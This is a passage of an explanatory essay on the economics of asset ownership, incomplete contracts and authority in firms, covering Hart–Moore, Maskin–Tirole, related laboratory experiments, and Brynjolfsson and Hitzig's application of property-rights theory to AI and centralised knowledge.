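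*Asset Ownership and Investment Incentives Revisited* (1999), a follow-up by the same economists, applies both rules to a yacht, using new figures. The skipper can study the charts at a cost of 11, which raises the revenue from a joint cruise from 80 to 100. If the partners separate, a skipper who owns the yacht can earn 60 if he has studied and 50 if he hasn't. If he doesn't own it, he can earn 20 either way. The chef can earn 50 alone with the yacht and 20 without it.

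| What the alternative does | Owner | Skipper's income if he does not study | Skipper's income if he studies | Gain from studying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays while talks continue | Skipper | 55 | 70 | 15 |
| Pays while talks continue | Chef | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Ends the talks | Skipper | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Ends the talks | Chef | 30 | 50 | 20 |

Studying costs the skipper 11. If he can earn money during the talks, he therefore studies only when he owns the yacht, but if leaving would end the talks, he studies only when the chef owns it. In the second case, if he owns the yacht, he receives just enough to stop him leaving, so he gains only the 10 that studying adds to his income alone. If the chef owns it, she receives a fixed 50 and he keeps the rest, so he gains the full 20 that studying adds to the income from the joint cruise.

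Chiu (1998), in *Noncooperative Bargaining, Hostages, and Optimal Asset Ownership*, also finds that losing an asset may strengthen the loser's incentive to invest. The rule about complementary assets can fail too. De Meza and Lockwood find that if leaving ends the talks, strictly complementary assets should sometimes have separate owners and independent assets should sometimes have the same owner.

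Taken at face value, the objection implies that, under fairly weak assumptions, a manager would have the strongest incentive to invest when owning nothing at all. *Asset Ownership and Investment Incentives Revisited* derives this result, calls it unrealistic, and traces it to the assumption that an owner loses all the benefit of a partner's investment when the two separate. Suppose the skipper also has the keel altered so that the yacht can enter more ports, which brings his cost to 16. The alteration is worth 10 to whoever owns the yacht after a separation. If the chef owns the yacht, his work improves her alternative and he gains only 10. If he owns it, his own alternative rises from 50 to 70, so he gains 20. Because his cost is 16, he invests only if he owns the yacht, as in the original theory.

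Hart and Holmstrom (2002) accept that it is sometimes best to take assets away from someone to improve that person's incentives. The rules about complementary assets and indispensable people are therefore most reliable when a party can keep earning from its alternative during negotiations, or when much of a person's work stays in the asset after he leaves. When neither is true, someone applying the rules would have to find out what each side could do if it walked away.

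### Why power comes from things

The tycoon can buy the yacht but not the chef's skill, and the chef can leave whenever he likes. As Hart and Moore remark, a merger does not give a boss direct control over workers' human capital unless slavery is legal. But owning the yacht lets the tycoon keep the chef out of the galley. A chef whose cooking is valuable only on this yacht will learn what the tycoon likes, because he will later have to bargain with the tycoon for access.

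If the chef could cook the same dishes equally well in any kitchen, the tycoon would gain no more power over him by buying his catering business than the client gained over his lawyer by buying the lawyer's firm. Hart and Moore conclude that without any non-human assets, it is unclear what anyone would have authority over. They suspect that any theory of the firm needs such assets, though they allow that intangible ones, such as goodwill, may serve as well as machines.

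The theory therefore distinguishes things, which can be owned, from skills, which stay with the people who have them. Who should own a thing depends largely on which people need it. Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, objects that the Hart and Moore model, taken literally, explains only why individuals own assets. That is a serious gap, since most business assets belong to companies. But the distinction between things and skills also matters for a company, because employees who leave take their skills with them but not the company's machines.

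### When know-how becomes an asset

AI may move some skills across that line. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) uses the property-rights theory to work out what would follow. It starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy because much of the necessary knowledge is local and hard to put into words. The principle behind the paper, according to slides by Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) that list OpenAI as one of Hitzig's affiliations, is to keep knowledge and decisions in the same place. Hayek advised leaving decisions with the people who have the knowledge, but AI may make it possible to move the knowledge instead.

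Their model has two local managers and a headquarters, as in a café franchise. The managers can cooperate with headquarters but not with each other alone. Using the Shapley value, each manager invests until

⅓ V(all) + ⅙ V(pair) + ½ V(alone) = the cost of a little more investment

where V is the extra value of that investment when everybody cooperates, when only the manager and headquarters do, and when the manager is alone. The weights come from the orders of arrival. A manager arrives last in a third of the orders and finds only headquarters present in a sixth of them. In the remaining half headquarters has not arrived, so the manager can count only on what she can do alone. The condition for headquarters is

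⅓ H(all) + ⅙ [H(with manager 1) + H(with manager 2)] + ⅓ H(alone) = the cost of a little more investment

where H is the extra value of its own investment in each case.

The comparison depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ (lambda), is the factor by which an investment becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés' assets together. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the fraction of an investment's value that a manager can obtain without headquarters. Let v be the extra value of a manager's investment when she and headquarters use only her own café's assets. Her incentive is then

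- ⅓ V(all) + ⅙ λv if headquarters owns both cafés
- ⅓ V(all) + ⅙ v + ½ αv if each manager owns a café.

Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, because it can then do something alone. So if λ > 1 + 3α, central ownership gives everyone a stronger incentive and produces more in total.

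For example, suppose an extra hour spent learning the neighbourhood's tastes is worth $60 to a manager and headquarters together, and the manager could get a fifth of that by herself. Then α is 0.2, and the condition requires λ to be greater than 1.6. If λ is 2, central ownership contributes 2 × $60 ÷ 6 = $20 to her incentive, and local ownership contributes $10 + $6 = $16. Her share from cooperation among all three is the same in both cases, so central ownership is better. If λ is 1.5, central ownership contributes $15, which is less than the $16 from local ownership. Central ownership may still produce more in total if headquarters' own investment is important enough, because the condition on λ is sufficient but not necessary.

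### Know-how that cannot move

The example so far assumes that headquarters can run a café as soon as it owns the ovens. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig next suppose that the ovens are useless without the local manager's know-how, which she can't transfer. Even if headquarters owns both sets of ovens, when it cooperates with only one manager it can use only the ovens at her café, so the multiplier disappears from the comparison. Central ownership now contributes $10 to her incentive, while local ownership still contributes $16.

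Headquarters has the same incentive under either arrangement, because it can do nothing with the ovens alone. Proposition 2 of the paper therefore states that if know-how is inalienable, the managers should own the assets that go with it. This is another form of the rule about complementary assets, since the know-how and the ovens belong together and only the ovens can be transferred.

AI could change that by turning the know-how into something headquarters can own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways this happens. AI systems make existing records easier to use, for example by reading scanned documents. They learn from recordings and transcripts of experts at work, which captures skills that people find hard to explain. And they find patterns that no person could have listed, as in fraud detection. Once the know-how is in a database or a model, headquarters can own it together with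 the ovens. The condition on λ and α applies again, and central ownership contributes $20 in the example instead of $10.

Headquarters must also be able to handle all that information. With N managers and a headquarters that can process only K of their cafés, the sufficient condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

if the managers are alike. With ten cafés and α still at 0.2, λ must be greater than about 1.24 if headquarters can process all ten, and about 2.49 if it can process only five. AI that reads more information at once raises K and so makes the condition easier to meet. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that the symmetry in this version is a strong assumption, since λ stays the same however many cafés headquarters coordinates.

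### The evidence, and reasons for local control

Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence is about older information technology. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to give out samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to choose what each store would stock, instead of managers in the stores. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent, and firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown larger.

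These cases show that better information can shift decisions away from local managers, but they are weaker evidence about ownership. The Mrs. Fields system changed who made the decisions in a shop, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not report that it changed who owned the ovens. Retail concentration may also have causes other than the transfer of know-how. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. Their one example of an AI model running a business is a small shop that lost money.

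They also describe several forces that favour local control:

- People still do better at some tasks that depend on touch or on reading other people, and on rare cases for which there is little data.
- Distance causes delay. A signal from Earth takes several minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act without waiting for instructions.
- The law may require a human decision or limit how much data one company can collect, and people may want a human judge or pilot whatever a machine can do.

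Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these forces to apply to a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though they say local decisions may keep an advantage in turbulent periods. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by DBx (2026) on the blog Cafe Hayek, however, the AI company Thinking Machines holds that productive knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting, and that gathering it for a central intelligence is difficult in the same way as central planning. Its being fleeting matters most, because even if AI could record everything a café manager knows today, somebody would have to keep learning what her customers want next year.

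They also argue that contracts among machines will still be incomplete, so AI agents spread across an organisation may need residual control rights to act when something unforeseen happens. Their model doesn't establish this. In the model, two managers and a headquarters each invest because they will receive a share of the gains. An AI agent that receives no share has no such incentive, so ownership can't strengthen it. There may be good reasons to let an agent decide what its instructions leave open, such as speed, but they differ from the reasons the tycoon should own the yacht, which concern incentives to invest.

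### An agent's skill has an owner

When an employee who books a company's travel resigns, the company keeps its email account and booking passwords but loses her skill, which it can't own. Much of an AI agent's ability is in its model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. A company can own the file that contains the weights, copy it and refuse to let others use it, so the weights are a non-human asset in Hart and Moore's sense.

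The agent itself therefore has no place in the bargaining. It can't take its skill to a competitor or hold out for better pay. The deployer, the business that sets the agent to work, still has to bargain for that skill, usually with the model provider, the company that runs the model and can withdraw access to it. The provider's bargaining position depends on the alternatives. If another model could do the travel bookings just as well, the provider would have little to bargain with, like the replaceable skipper. If only one model would do, the provider would resemble the tycoon, and the deployer would be in the position of a chef on someone else's yacht.

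Some of the agent's usefulness will come from local know-how, such as a file that records which hotels the sales staff like and which clients expect a visit in person. If any model can use the file, the deployer can change providers without losing the file's value. If only one provider's model can use it, the file and access to the model are complementary assets with different owners, and the deployer has less reason to improve the file.

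Someone also has to acquire that know-how. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that AI may weaken people's incentive to invest in their skills, but their condition for central ownership leaves out one way this could happen. They count a manager's investment only when she takes part, even after her know-how has become transferable. If headquarters could keep a fifth of its value without her, the $20 that central ownership contributed to her incentive would fall to $16, no more than she would get from owning the café, and her share from cooperation among all three would fall too. She would then have less reason to learn than a manager who owned her café, and central ownership would be better only if headquarters' investment made up the difference.

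## Why contracts stay incomplete

In all these models, the case for ownership assumes that the parties cannot write a contract that would achieve the same result. Grossman and Hart's reason was that nobody can describe the right kind of coal ten years ahead. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, accept that people often cannot describe the future but argue that this alone does not make ownership necessary.

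The ownership models assume that people can estimate the payoffs from a trade they cannot yet describe. The plant's manager cannot describe the coal he will need, but he can decide how much to spend on a boiler because he can estimate what it might earn. If he can foresee his possible payoffs, he and the mine's manager can write the contract in terms of those payoffs and fill in the physical details later, when both can see them.

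Maskin and Tirole illustrate this with a simple sale. Only one kind of good will be useful to the buyer, and nobody can yet say which. The contract lets the seller describe a good when the time comes. The buyer can then accept it and pay its full value, or reject it and pay nothing. The seller earns nothing by describing a useless good, so he describes the useful one. The buyer and seller can use an upfront payment to divide the gain however they like.

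### A contract that does the work of ownership

The contract has to be more elaborate if the payment should depend on something both parties know but cannot prove to a court, such as the mine's cost. Hart explains why such a payment might be needed. If the contract simply lets the plant make a final offer for the coal, the plant will offer barely more than the mine's cost and keep nearly all the gain. The plant's manager then has good reason to invest, but the mine's manager has no reason to find cheaper ways to dig, because any saving would lower the offer.

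Owning the mine would help her because she could sell the coal elsewhere. Suppose ownership guaranteed her a net income of 20 minus half her cost, so she kept half of every saving. A contract could give her the same net income without ownership by paying her 20 plus half her cost, but then she would exaggerate the cost.

Maskin and Tirole's solution is a game that the parties write into the contract and play when the coal is due. Hart's version has three steps:

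- The manager announces her cost. If the plant accepts the figure, it pays according to the formula.
- If the plant thinks the figure is too high, it can challenge by naming a lower one. The manager then pays a large fine to a third party.
- The manager decides whether to supply the coal at a price halfway between the two figures. If she supplies it, the plant receives the fine. If she refuses, the plant pays a fine of the same size to the third party.

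Suppose the coal is worth 50 to the plant and the fine is 100. The manager announces a cost of 14 and the plant can challenge at 10, so the test price is 12. The table compares a lying manager with an honest one.

| True cost | Plant's response to "14" | Manager's choice at 12 | Manager ends up with | Plant ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Accepts | None | 17 | 23 |
| 10 | Challenges | Supplies | −98 | 138 |
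| 14 | Accepts | None | 13 | 23 |
| 14 | Challenges | Refuses | −100 | −100 |

A manager whose cost is really 10 makes 2 by supplying at 12, so she supplies and reveals that she lied. The plant therefore gains by challenging her, and she does better to announce 10 from the start and earn 15. A manager whose cost is really 14 would lose 2 by supplying at 12, so she refuses. The challenge then fails and costs the plant 100, so a plant that understands the game won't challenge an honest figure.

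An honest manager also loses 100 if the plant challenges her, because she pays the fine before the test and doesn't get it back. In theory the plant never challenges an honest manager, but in practice she has to trust it to recognize that doing so would be against its own interest.

Maskin and Tirole prove that, under fairly broad conditions, parties who can commit themselves to such a contract do as well as if they had been able to describe the future in advance. The contract can therefore do better than ownership. In the earlier worked example, the best choice of owner gave a total of 91.5 out of a possible 104, and a contract of this kind could in principle reach 104. The parties need not play the full game, because one of them can propose a single action and the threat of the game keeps the proposal fair.

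Maskin and Tirole's result has exceptions. Suppose a widget comes out blue if the worker made an effort and red if he shirked, but nobody cares about the colour. A contract that mentioned colour could reward effort exactly. But if nobody thought of colour beforehand, no game can get the parties to reveal it later, because neither party's preferences depend on it. Still, Maskin and Tirole say virtually all the incomplete-contract models they know of meet the conditions for their result.

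Maskin and Tirole don't expect anyone to sign such a contract. They object to models in which people calculate their payoffs perfectly yet cannot use the calculation to write a better contract. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) calls the literature's conceptual achievements valuable and disputes only its foundations. On this view, the concept of residual control still describes who decides matters that an actual contract leaves out, but economists have not explained why the parties left them out. Maskin and Tirole suggest that people may choose simple arrangements such as ownership when a complicated contract would gain them little.

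### If the parties can tear up the contract

The fines deter lying only if the parties actually pay them. After a challenge, the manager whose cost is 10 but who announced 14 is supposed to supply at 12. If she refuses, the contract requires each side to pay 100 to a third party, and no coal is traded. Both would rather cancel the fines and trade. The coal is worth 50 and costs 10, so splitting the gain of 40 equally gives them 20 each.

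She therefore gets 20 by refusing and −98 by supplying, so the test no longer reveals her lie. The plant would get 20 by challenging her false figure and 23 by accepting it, so it accepts it.

Ilya Segal's work and Hart and Moore's *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) used this weakness to restore the role of ownership. According to Hart, the argument assumes that the parties can always renegotiate, that they cannot use a third party, and that neither minds risk. If so, clever contracts lose their advantage and the 1986 theory holds.

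Maskin and Tirole doubt that rational parties would leave themselves free to renegotiate. The parties could register the contract publicly and add a clause that lets either of them collect a large penalty by revealing a second agreement. Each would then have a reason to betray the other. Hart pointed out to them that the parties might avoid such a clause by trading through a middleman.

The assumption about risk may be easier to attack. Suppose that after a failed challenge, the plant must take a large gamble with the manager instead of paying a third party. They can design the gamble so that it is worth nothing to her, while the plant's manager, who dislikes risk, would pay a lot to avoid it. She then gains nothing by making a valid challenge fail, and he still suffers for making a false one. Maskin and Tirole show that even slight risk aversion is enough for this to work if there is no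 limit on the sums at stake.

Where ownership still matters, the rules about who should own what may change. In *Two Remarks on the Property-Rights Literature*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) give conditions under which the best contract only assigns ownership. But among contracts that involve only the two parties, they find that joint ownership is best if each party has an option to sell his share. In Hart and Moore's 1990 model, which has no such options, joint ownership is generally not the best arrangement.

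### If the parties are slightly unsure what the other knows

The game also requires both sides to know the facts and to know that the other side knows them. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) shows that an arbitrarily small departure from this condition can stop such games from revealing even the approximate truth.

Economists have tested one version in the laboratory. A good is worth either 70 or 20 to a buyer, and the parties want the price to be half its value. The buyer announces "high" and pays 35, or announces "low" and pays 10, unless the seller challenges the announcement. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and may then buy the good for 25 if he announced "low", or for 75 if he announced "high". If he buys, the seller receives both the price and the fine. If he declines, there is no sale and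 the seller also pays 25.

Now suppose that each party sees a separate signal of the value that is almost always right. The buyer's signal is low, he honestly announces "low", and the seller challenges. If the buyer believes that sellers challenge only buyers who lie, he must conclude that this seller saw a high signal. One of the two signals is wrong and he can't tell which, so he expects the good to be worth 45 on average and buys it for 25. A seller who foresees this will get 50 from a successful challenge and only 10 from accepting the announcement, so she will challenge honest buyers too, which makes the buyer's belief false.

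Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a wide class of contractual games has a similar weakness. They argue that outside options can improve matters when the parties have different information, and that owning an asset is one way to have such an option.

*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) questions how widely the result applies, arguing that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else. The point has some force in the coal example, since a manager who knows that her cost is 14 won't change her mind because the plant says 10. But the plant still has to decide whether to challenge, and it may be unsure of her cost.

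### The game in a laboratory

In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018), Aghion, Fehr and colleagues had 348 students at the University of Melbourne play this game for money. Each student was either a buyer or a seller for all 20 rounds, with a new partner in each round of a treatment. In ten rounds, both players knew the value for certain. In the other ten, each saw a signal that was right either 95 or 90 per cent of the time.

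When information was certain, the later stages worked almost as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4 per cent of lies and only 4.1 per cent of honest "high" announcements, and buyers accepted the offer of 25 after more than 90 per cent of challenged lies. Buyers should therefore have told the truth. But when the good was worth 70, they announced "low" 30.8 per cent of the time. The rate was still about a quarter in the last few rounds, and close to 40 per cent at the end of longer sessions.

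To find out why, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues ran further sessions with 90 participants and paid buyers for accurate estimates of how sellers would behave. Buyers overestimated how often sellers would challenge an honest "high" announcement, at 30.4 per cent when the actual rate was 9.1 per cent. They underestimated how often sellers would challenge a lie, at 58.7 per cent when the actual rate was 85.0 per cent.

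A buyer with a good worth 70 who tells the truth earns 35 if the seller doesn't challenge him and loses 25 if the seller does. If he lies, he earns 60 if the lie succeeds and 20 if the seller challenges it and he accepts the offer. At the actual challenge rates, honesty earns more on average than lying (about 30 versus 26), but at the rates buyers estimated on average, it earns less (about 17 versus 37).

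Most of the truthful announcements also came from buyers whose estimates implied that they would earn more by lying. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues conclude that much of the honesty came from a preference for honesty, not from the incentives. Buyers who always lied never saw how sellers treated an honest announcement, so they had no chance to correct their fear of making one.

Greater uncertainty led to more lying. Buyers with a high signal lied 45.9 per cent of the time when signals were 95 per cent accurate and 52.2 per cent when they were 90 per cent accurate. In a separate test, even at 99 per cent accuracy, lying was about as common as at 95 per cent.

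In a simpler game, sellers could not challenge a "high" announcement. When information was certain, this reduced the rate of lying by 15.6 percentage points, and the rate fell to 7.1 per cent when the simpler game was played second. This is good evidence that fear of an unjustified challenge had caused many of the lies. However, the simpler game can't replace the full one when both sides have something to reveal.

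Businesses might do better than the students because, as Maskin suggested to the experimenters, parties who design their own contract would discuss how to act under it and so might trust each other more. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues present their results as part of the explanation of why ownership matters. But nobody in the experiment owned an asset that could be used elsewhere, so the results show that the contractual substitute is unreliable without showing that ownership would have done better.

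### Contracts and what people feel entitled to

Zingales recalls that Hart argued with Maskin and Tirole for more than a decade before accepting that their criticism was valid. Hart knows of no real contract that uses their games, and he concludes that the parties are not fully rational. He rejects the explanation that judges would not understand or enforce the games, because there are many smart judges, who would eventually have learned to. He also finds the assumptions behind the 1999 defence of ownership too strong.

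In 2008 Hart and Moore proposed that a contract matters because it sets what each side feels entitled to. They assume that even a detailed contract leaves room for a party to perform badly without breaking it. A seller can deliver slightly poor quality, and a buyer can withhold information that would make the seller's job easier. They call this shading. People shade when they feel badly treated, and each person feels entitled to the best result that the contract permits and the other side could accept.

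People accept a contract's terms as fair because they agreed to them when both sides could still go elsewhere. Resentment comes from choices that the contract leaves for one party to make later. Maskin and Tirole's games also cause resentment, since they leave such choices open.

Hart gives an example with numbers. A part is worth 20 to the buyer. It will cost the seller 10 or, with probability π, 16. Both will see the cost, but a court won't. Hart assumes that the seller has no money to pay upfront and, at first, that the two cannot renegotiate. The buyer can offer one of two contracts:

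- A flexible contract lets him choose any price from 10 to 16 later. He pays 16 if the cost is 16, and trade always takes place. If the cost is 10, he pays 10, and the seller resents not getting 16.
- A rigid contract fixes the price at 10. Nobody has a choice to resent, but there is no trade if the cost is 16.

Let θ (theta) be the harm the seller does to the buyer for each dollar of grievance. It lies between 0 and 1. When the cost is 10, the flexible contract gives the buyer 10 − 6θ instead of 10. When the cost is 16, it gives him 4 instead of nothing. The rigid contract is therefore better for him if

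6θ(1 − π) > 4π

If θ is one half, this is true whenever the chance of a high cost is below about 43 per cent. The buyer won't offer a higher price to reduce the resentment, because an extra dollar would reduce the shading by only 50 cents.

So the parties may knowingly choose a contract that sometimes prevents a worthwhile trade. Such waste could not occur in the 1986 model. The drawback of the new theory is that it relies on particular assumptions about fairness, when economists have many ways to model people who are not fully rational.

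### Testing the theory of entitlement

Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested these assumptions in an experiment published in 2011. Hart describes it with simplified figures that match the example. Each buyer offered either a rigid or a flexible contract to two sellers, who competed for it in an auction. The auction set the price in a rigid contract or the minimum price in a flexible one, starting at 10 and usually ending close to that. The players then learned the cost, and under a flexible contract the buyer chose a price of up to 16. After a trade, the seller could pay a small amount to impose a large loss on the buyer.

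Buyers chose rigid contracts a significant fraction of the time and made more profit from them than from flexible ones. If everyone were rational and selfish, every buyer would choose the flexible contract, because no seller would pay to hurt a buyer she would probably never meet again. Under flexible contracts, buyers paid more than 10 when the cost was 10, and many sellers still shaded. Under rigid contracts, sellers rarely shaded, even though a price of 10 left them with no profit. They seem to have accepted a poor price set by competition more readily than a better one chosen by the buyer.

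Later experiments suggest that the advantage of rigid contracts depends on how much the parties can talk. When Fehr, Hart and Zehnder let buyers explain in a message how they would set the price, flexible contracts did better, though the trade-off remained. When Brandts, Ellman and Charness let people communicate freely in a somewhat different setting, flexible contracts did better than rigid ones. Renegotiation, by contrast, made rigid contracts more attractive because the parties could rescue a trade when the cost was high, although some sellers then shaded.

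Hart and the lawyer David Frydlinger have since proposed that parties to a long contract agree on guiding principles, such as loyalty and equity, for handling unforeseen events. In the example, the parties might keep the flexible price but agree that it should follow the seller's cost. A seller whose cost was 10 would then have less reason to feel entitled to 16. The experiment with messages gives this idea some indirect support.

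Williamson's objection to a general promise of responsible behaviour still applies to some extent, since a court may not be able to determine what loyalty requires. But if Hart's theory is right, a principle can be useful even if no court can enforce it, as long as it brings the parties' expectations closer together before one of them has to make a decision.

### What ownership does in the newer theory

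If contracts work this way, ownership still matters, but not necessarily through its effect on investment. When a rigid contract prevents a trade, each side falls back on what it can do alone, which depends on the assets it owns. Ownership also affects how much the parties can gain from trading with each other, and so how much they can feel cheated of. In 2009, Hart used these ideas to build a theory of ownership based on uncertainty about future payoffs, without relationship-specific investment.

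The theory also brings back authority over people, which the 1986 model set aside in favour of control over assets. Suppose the parties don't yet know which task the buyer will need. Hart and Moore find that, under some assumptions, they should fix the pay in advance and let one side choose the task, so that they have less to resent. The arrangement looks like employment if the buyer chooses and like independent contracting if the seller does.

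Hart and Bengt Holmstrom apply the same idea to two firms that need to adopt a common technology. As separate firms, they may fail to agree or may shade after agreeing. If they merge, one boss can order the change, but he won't take full account of how much it hurts the workers. The better arrangement depends on which loss is larger, even if nobody has invested anything beforehand.

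## Control without ownership

If a boss has the right to order a change but only a subordinate knows which change to order, the boss may approve whatever the subordinate suggests. The subordinate then controls the decision without having any right to it. Aghion and Tirole model this situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". In one of their examples, shareholders have limited control over a board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

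### Why the boss follows the subordinate

Suppose the power plant owns the coal mine, so the plant's manager has the right to choose which seam to open next. The seams all look alike to anyone who hasn't investigated them, and some would be ruinous to open. Both he and the mine's manager can investigate.

If he learns what each seam is worth, he picks the one he likes best and her opinion makes no difference. If he learns nothing, he won't pick at random, because he might open a ruinous seam, so he either accepts her recommendation or opens none. She may recommend a seam because it is pleasant to work, but it will still be worth something to him on average, so he accepts.

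Aghion and Tirole use B for the value to him of his favourite seam and b for the value to her of hers. Her favourite is worth αB to him on average, and his is worth βb to her. The numbers α (alpha) and β (beta) are above 0 and at most 1, and they are higher the more closely the two managers' interests agree. E is the chance that he learns what the seams are worth, and e is the chance that she does. Before the cost of investigating, he expects

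EB + (1 − E)eαB

and she expects

Eβb + (1 − E)eb

The seam is therefore her choice with probability (1 − E)e, although she has no right to choose it.

His right to approve seams may still be useful when he knows nothing about them. If she can prove what she has found, he can refuse to approve any seam until she shows him that it isn't ruinous.

### Oversight and initiative

The mine's manager affects the choice only when the plant's manager has learned nothing. She therefore investigates until

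(1 − E)b = g′(e)

where g(e) is the cost of her effort and g′(e) is the cost of a little more of it. If g(e) = e²/2, then g′(e) = e, so her effort is simply (1 − E)b. With b = 0.8, it is 0.6 if he has a 25 per cent chance of learning the facts, and 0.2 if he has a 75 per cent chance. Her chance of choosing the seam falls from 45 per cent to 5 per cent.

When nobody knows the right answer in advance, the more the boss finds out for himself, the less the subordinate gains by looking for it. Checking for theft works differently. Both sides already know that stealing is wrong, so an employee who expects more checks behaves better.

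He can lose more from her reduced initiative than he gains from his own knowledge. Suppose α is 0.9 and B is 1. If he never investigates, her effort is 0.8 and he expects 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If he learns the facts a quarter of the time, her effort falls to 0.6 and he expects 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.655, even before subtracting what he spends on investigating. If he learns them three-quarters of the time, he expects 0.795, so in this example a little oversight is worse for him than none, but a lot is better. If α were 0.3 instead, learning the facts a quarter of the time would raise what he expects from 0.24 to about 0.39.

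He can't just promise to investigate less, because he will still want to know which seam is best. Aghion and Tirole find that a superior can make the promise credible by taking on too many subordinates to supervise properly. Promising to play golf instead would not work, because he could always skip the golf. Urgency has a similar effect to having too many subordinates, because if every week of delay costs money, he will investigate only briefly before he approves her proposal.

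Rewarding results also shifts real authority to the subordinate, because she has more reason to find a profitable project and the boss has less reason to check. Aghion and Tirole suggest that this explains why General Electric's head office in the 1980s gave established businesses bonuses, strict budgets and little attention, but was closely involved in high-technology businesses, whose performance was harder to measure.

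The boss can also give the subordinate the formal right to decide. Her effort condition becomes

(1 − βE)b = g′(e)

With β = 0.5, her effort rises from 0.6 to 0.7 in the first case and from 0.2 to 0.5 in the second. But she will choose her own favourite seam even when he knows of one that suits him better. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a superior should be more willing to delegate a decision when it matters little to him and a lot to the subordinate, when he can trust her to make it, and when it is too new for him to have much experience of it.

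Under an intermediate arrangement, she can start work without permission, but he can stop it later at some loss to himself. He will intervene only if her choice is bad enough to justify that loss. She has more initiative than if she needed prior approval, and he has some protection against her worst choices.

Formal authority can also affect what she tells him. Suppose she has information that would make his investigation easier. She gets βb if he learns the facts and has a chance e of getting b if he doesn't, so she wants to help him only if β is greater than e. With β = 0.5, she will keep quiet if her effort is 0.6 and speak up if it is 0.2. If she had the right to decide, she would have no reason to keep quiet in this model, because he could only advise her.

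### When a promise not to overrule holds

Aghion and Tirole assume that a firm can give a subordinate an irrevocable right to decide. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) disagree, arguing in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. The boss can delegate only informally, through a relational contract, an understanding that the parties keep because they value their future dealings rather than because a court would enforce it.

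Suppose the plant's manager promises to approve whatever seam the mine's manager recommends, and the extra effort she makes as a result is worth $1 million a year to him. One year she recommends a seam that would cost him $3 million more than the one he prefers. If he overrules her, she will never trust the promise again. At an interest rate of 25 per cent, $1 million a year for ever is worth $4 million today, so he keeps his word. If the mine has only two more years to run, her future extra effort is worth $1.44 million to him, so he overrules her.

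The promise is therefore least reliable when a single decision is very important or the relationship is about to end. Aghion and Tirole similarly conclude that concern for reputation can lead a patient superior who will deal with many subordinates to overrule them only on important matters, while one who deals with a subordinate once will overrule her whenever he knows better.

Baker and colleagues claim that only the top has formal authority. This fits employees better than it fits a company's directors. As Aghion and Tirole point out, shareholders have formal authority only over specific matters, such as mergers and the election of directors. The plant could also sell the mine to the mine's manager. It would then need her consent to change which seam is mined, however tempting the change was.

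### Access as a source of power

A subordinate can also gain power from a skill that the business comes to need. People often acquire such skills by working with something someone else owns. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argue that a firm can give people power by regulating their access to critical resources, and that this may work better than giving them ownership.

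"Power in a Theory of the Firm" (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) argues that the power people get from access depends more on making the right investment than the power they get from ownership does. Suppose a mine's owner lets a surveyor into the old workings. She has no right to decide anything there, and if she learns nothing she gains no power. But if she becomes the only person who knows where the ground is safe, the owner has to bargain with her before digging. If she owned the mine, she would have bargaining power whether or not she had learned anything. The owner can shut her out, much as a deployer can revoke an AI agent's credentials, but she would still have her knowledge.

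Their other reason is that ownership can discourage people from specialising. Suppose a skipper and a marine biologist can earn 100 from research trips on a yacht, and the skipper could earn 60 from ordinary guests if he owned it. Turning the cabins into a laboratory would raise the research income to 120 but cut what he could earn from guests to 20. The biologist can earn nothing without him, and they split the gain from working together equally. If the skipper owns the yacht, the conversion would reduce his share from 80 to 70, so he doesn't do it.

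Now suppose a charter company owns the yacht and lets the two use it only for research, at a fixed fee. Neither can take ordinary guests instead, so they split the research income equally. The laboratory raises each share from 50 to 60 before the fee, so the skipper will build it if it costs him less than 10.

Rajan and Zingales use their theory to explain why third parties own assets that other people work with. Hart and Moore had found that an outsider who contributes nothing should not own an asset, because he would take a share of the gains. The charter company avoids that problem only if it keeps to its fixed fee.

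### Control that shifts with results

The parties can also agree at the start that control will pass from one to the other if circumstances change. Aghion and Bolton (1992) explain why they might want this, using a model of an investor and a manager who has no money of her own. The manager gets private benefits from the business, such as the satisfaction of pursuing her vision, while the investor cares only about profit.

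The following example uses invented figures and assumes that good and bad markets are equally likely. The investor receives all the profit.

| Market | Plan | Profit | Manager's private benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Manager's plan | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Good | Cut costs ruthlessly | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Bad | Manager's plan | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Bad | Close and sell the assets | 70 | 0 | 70 |

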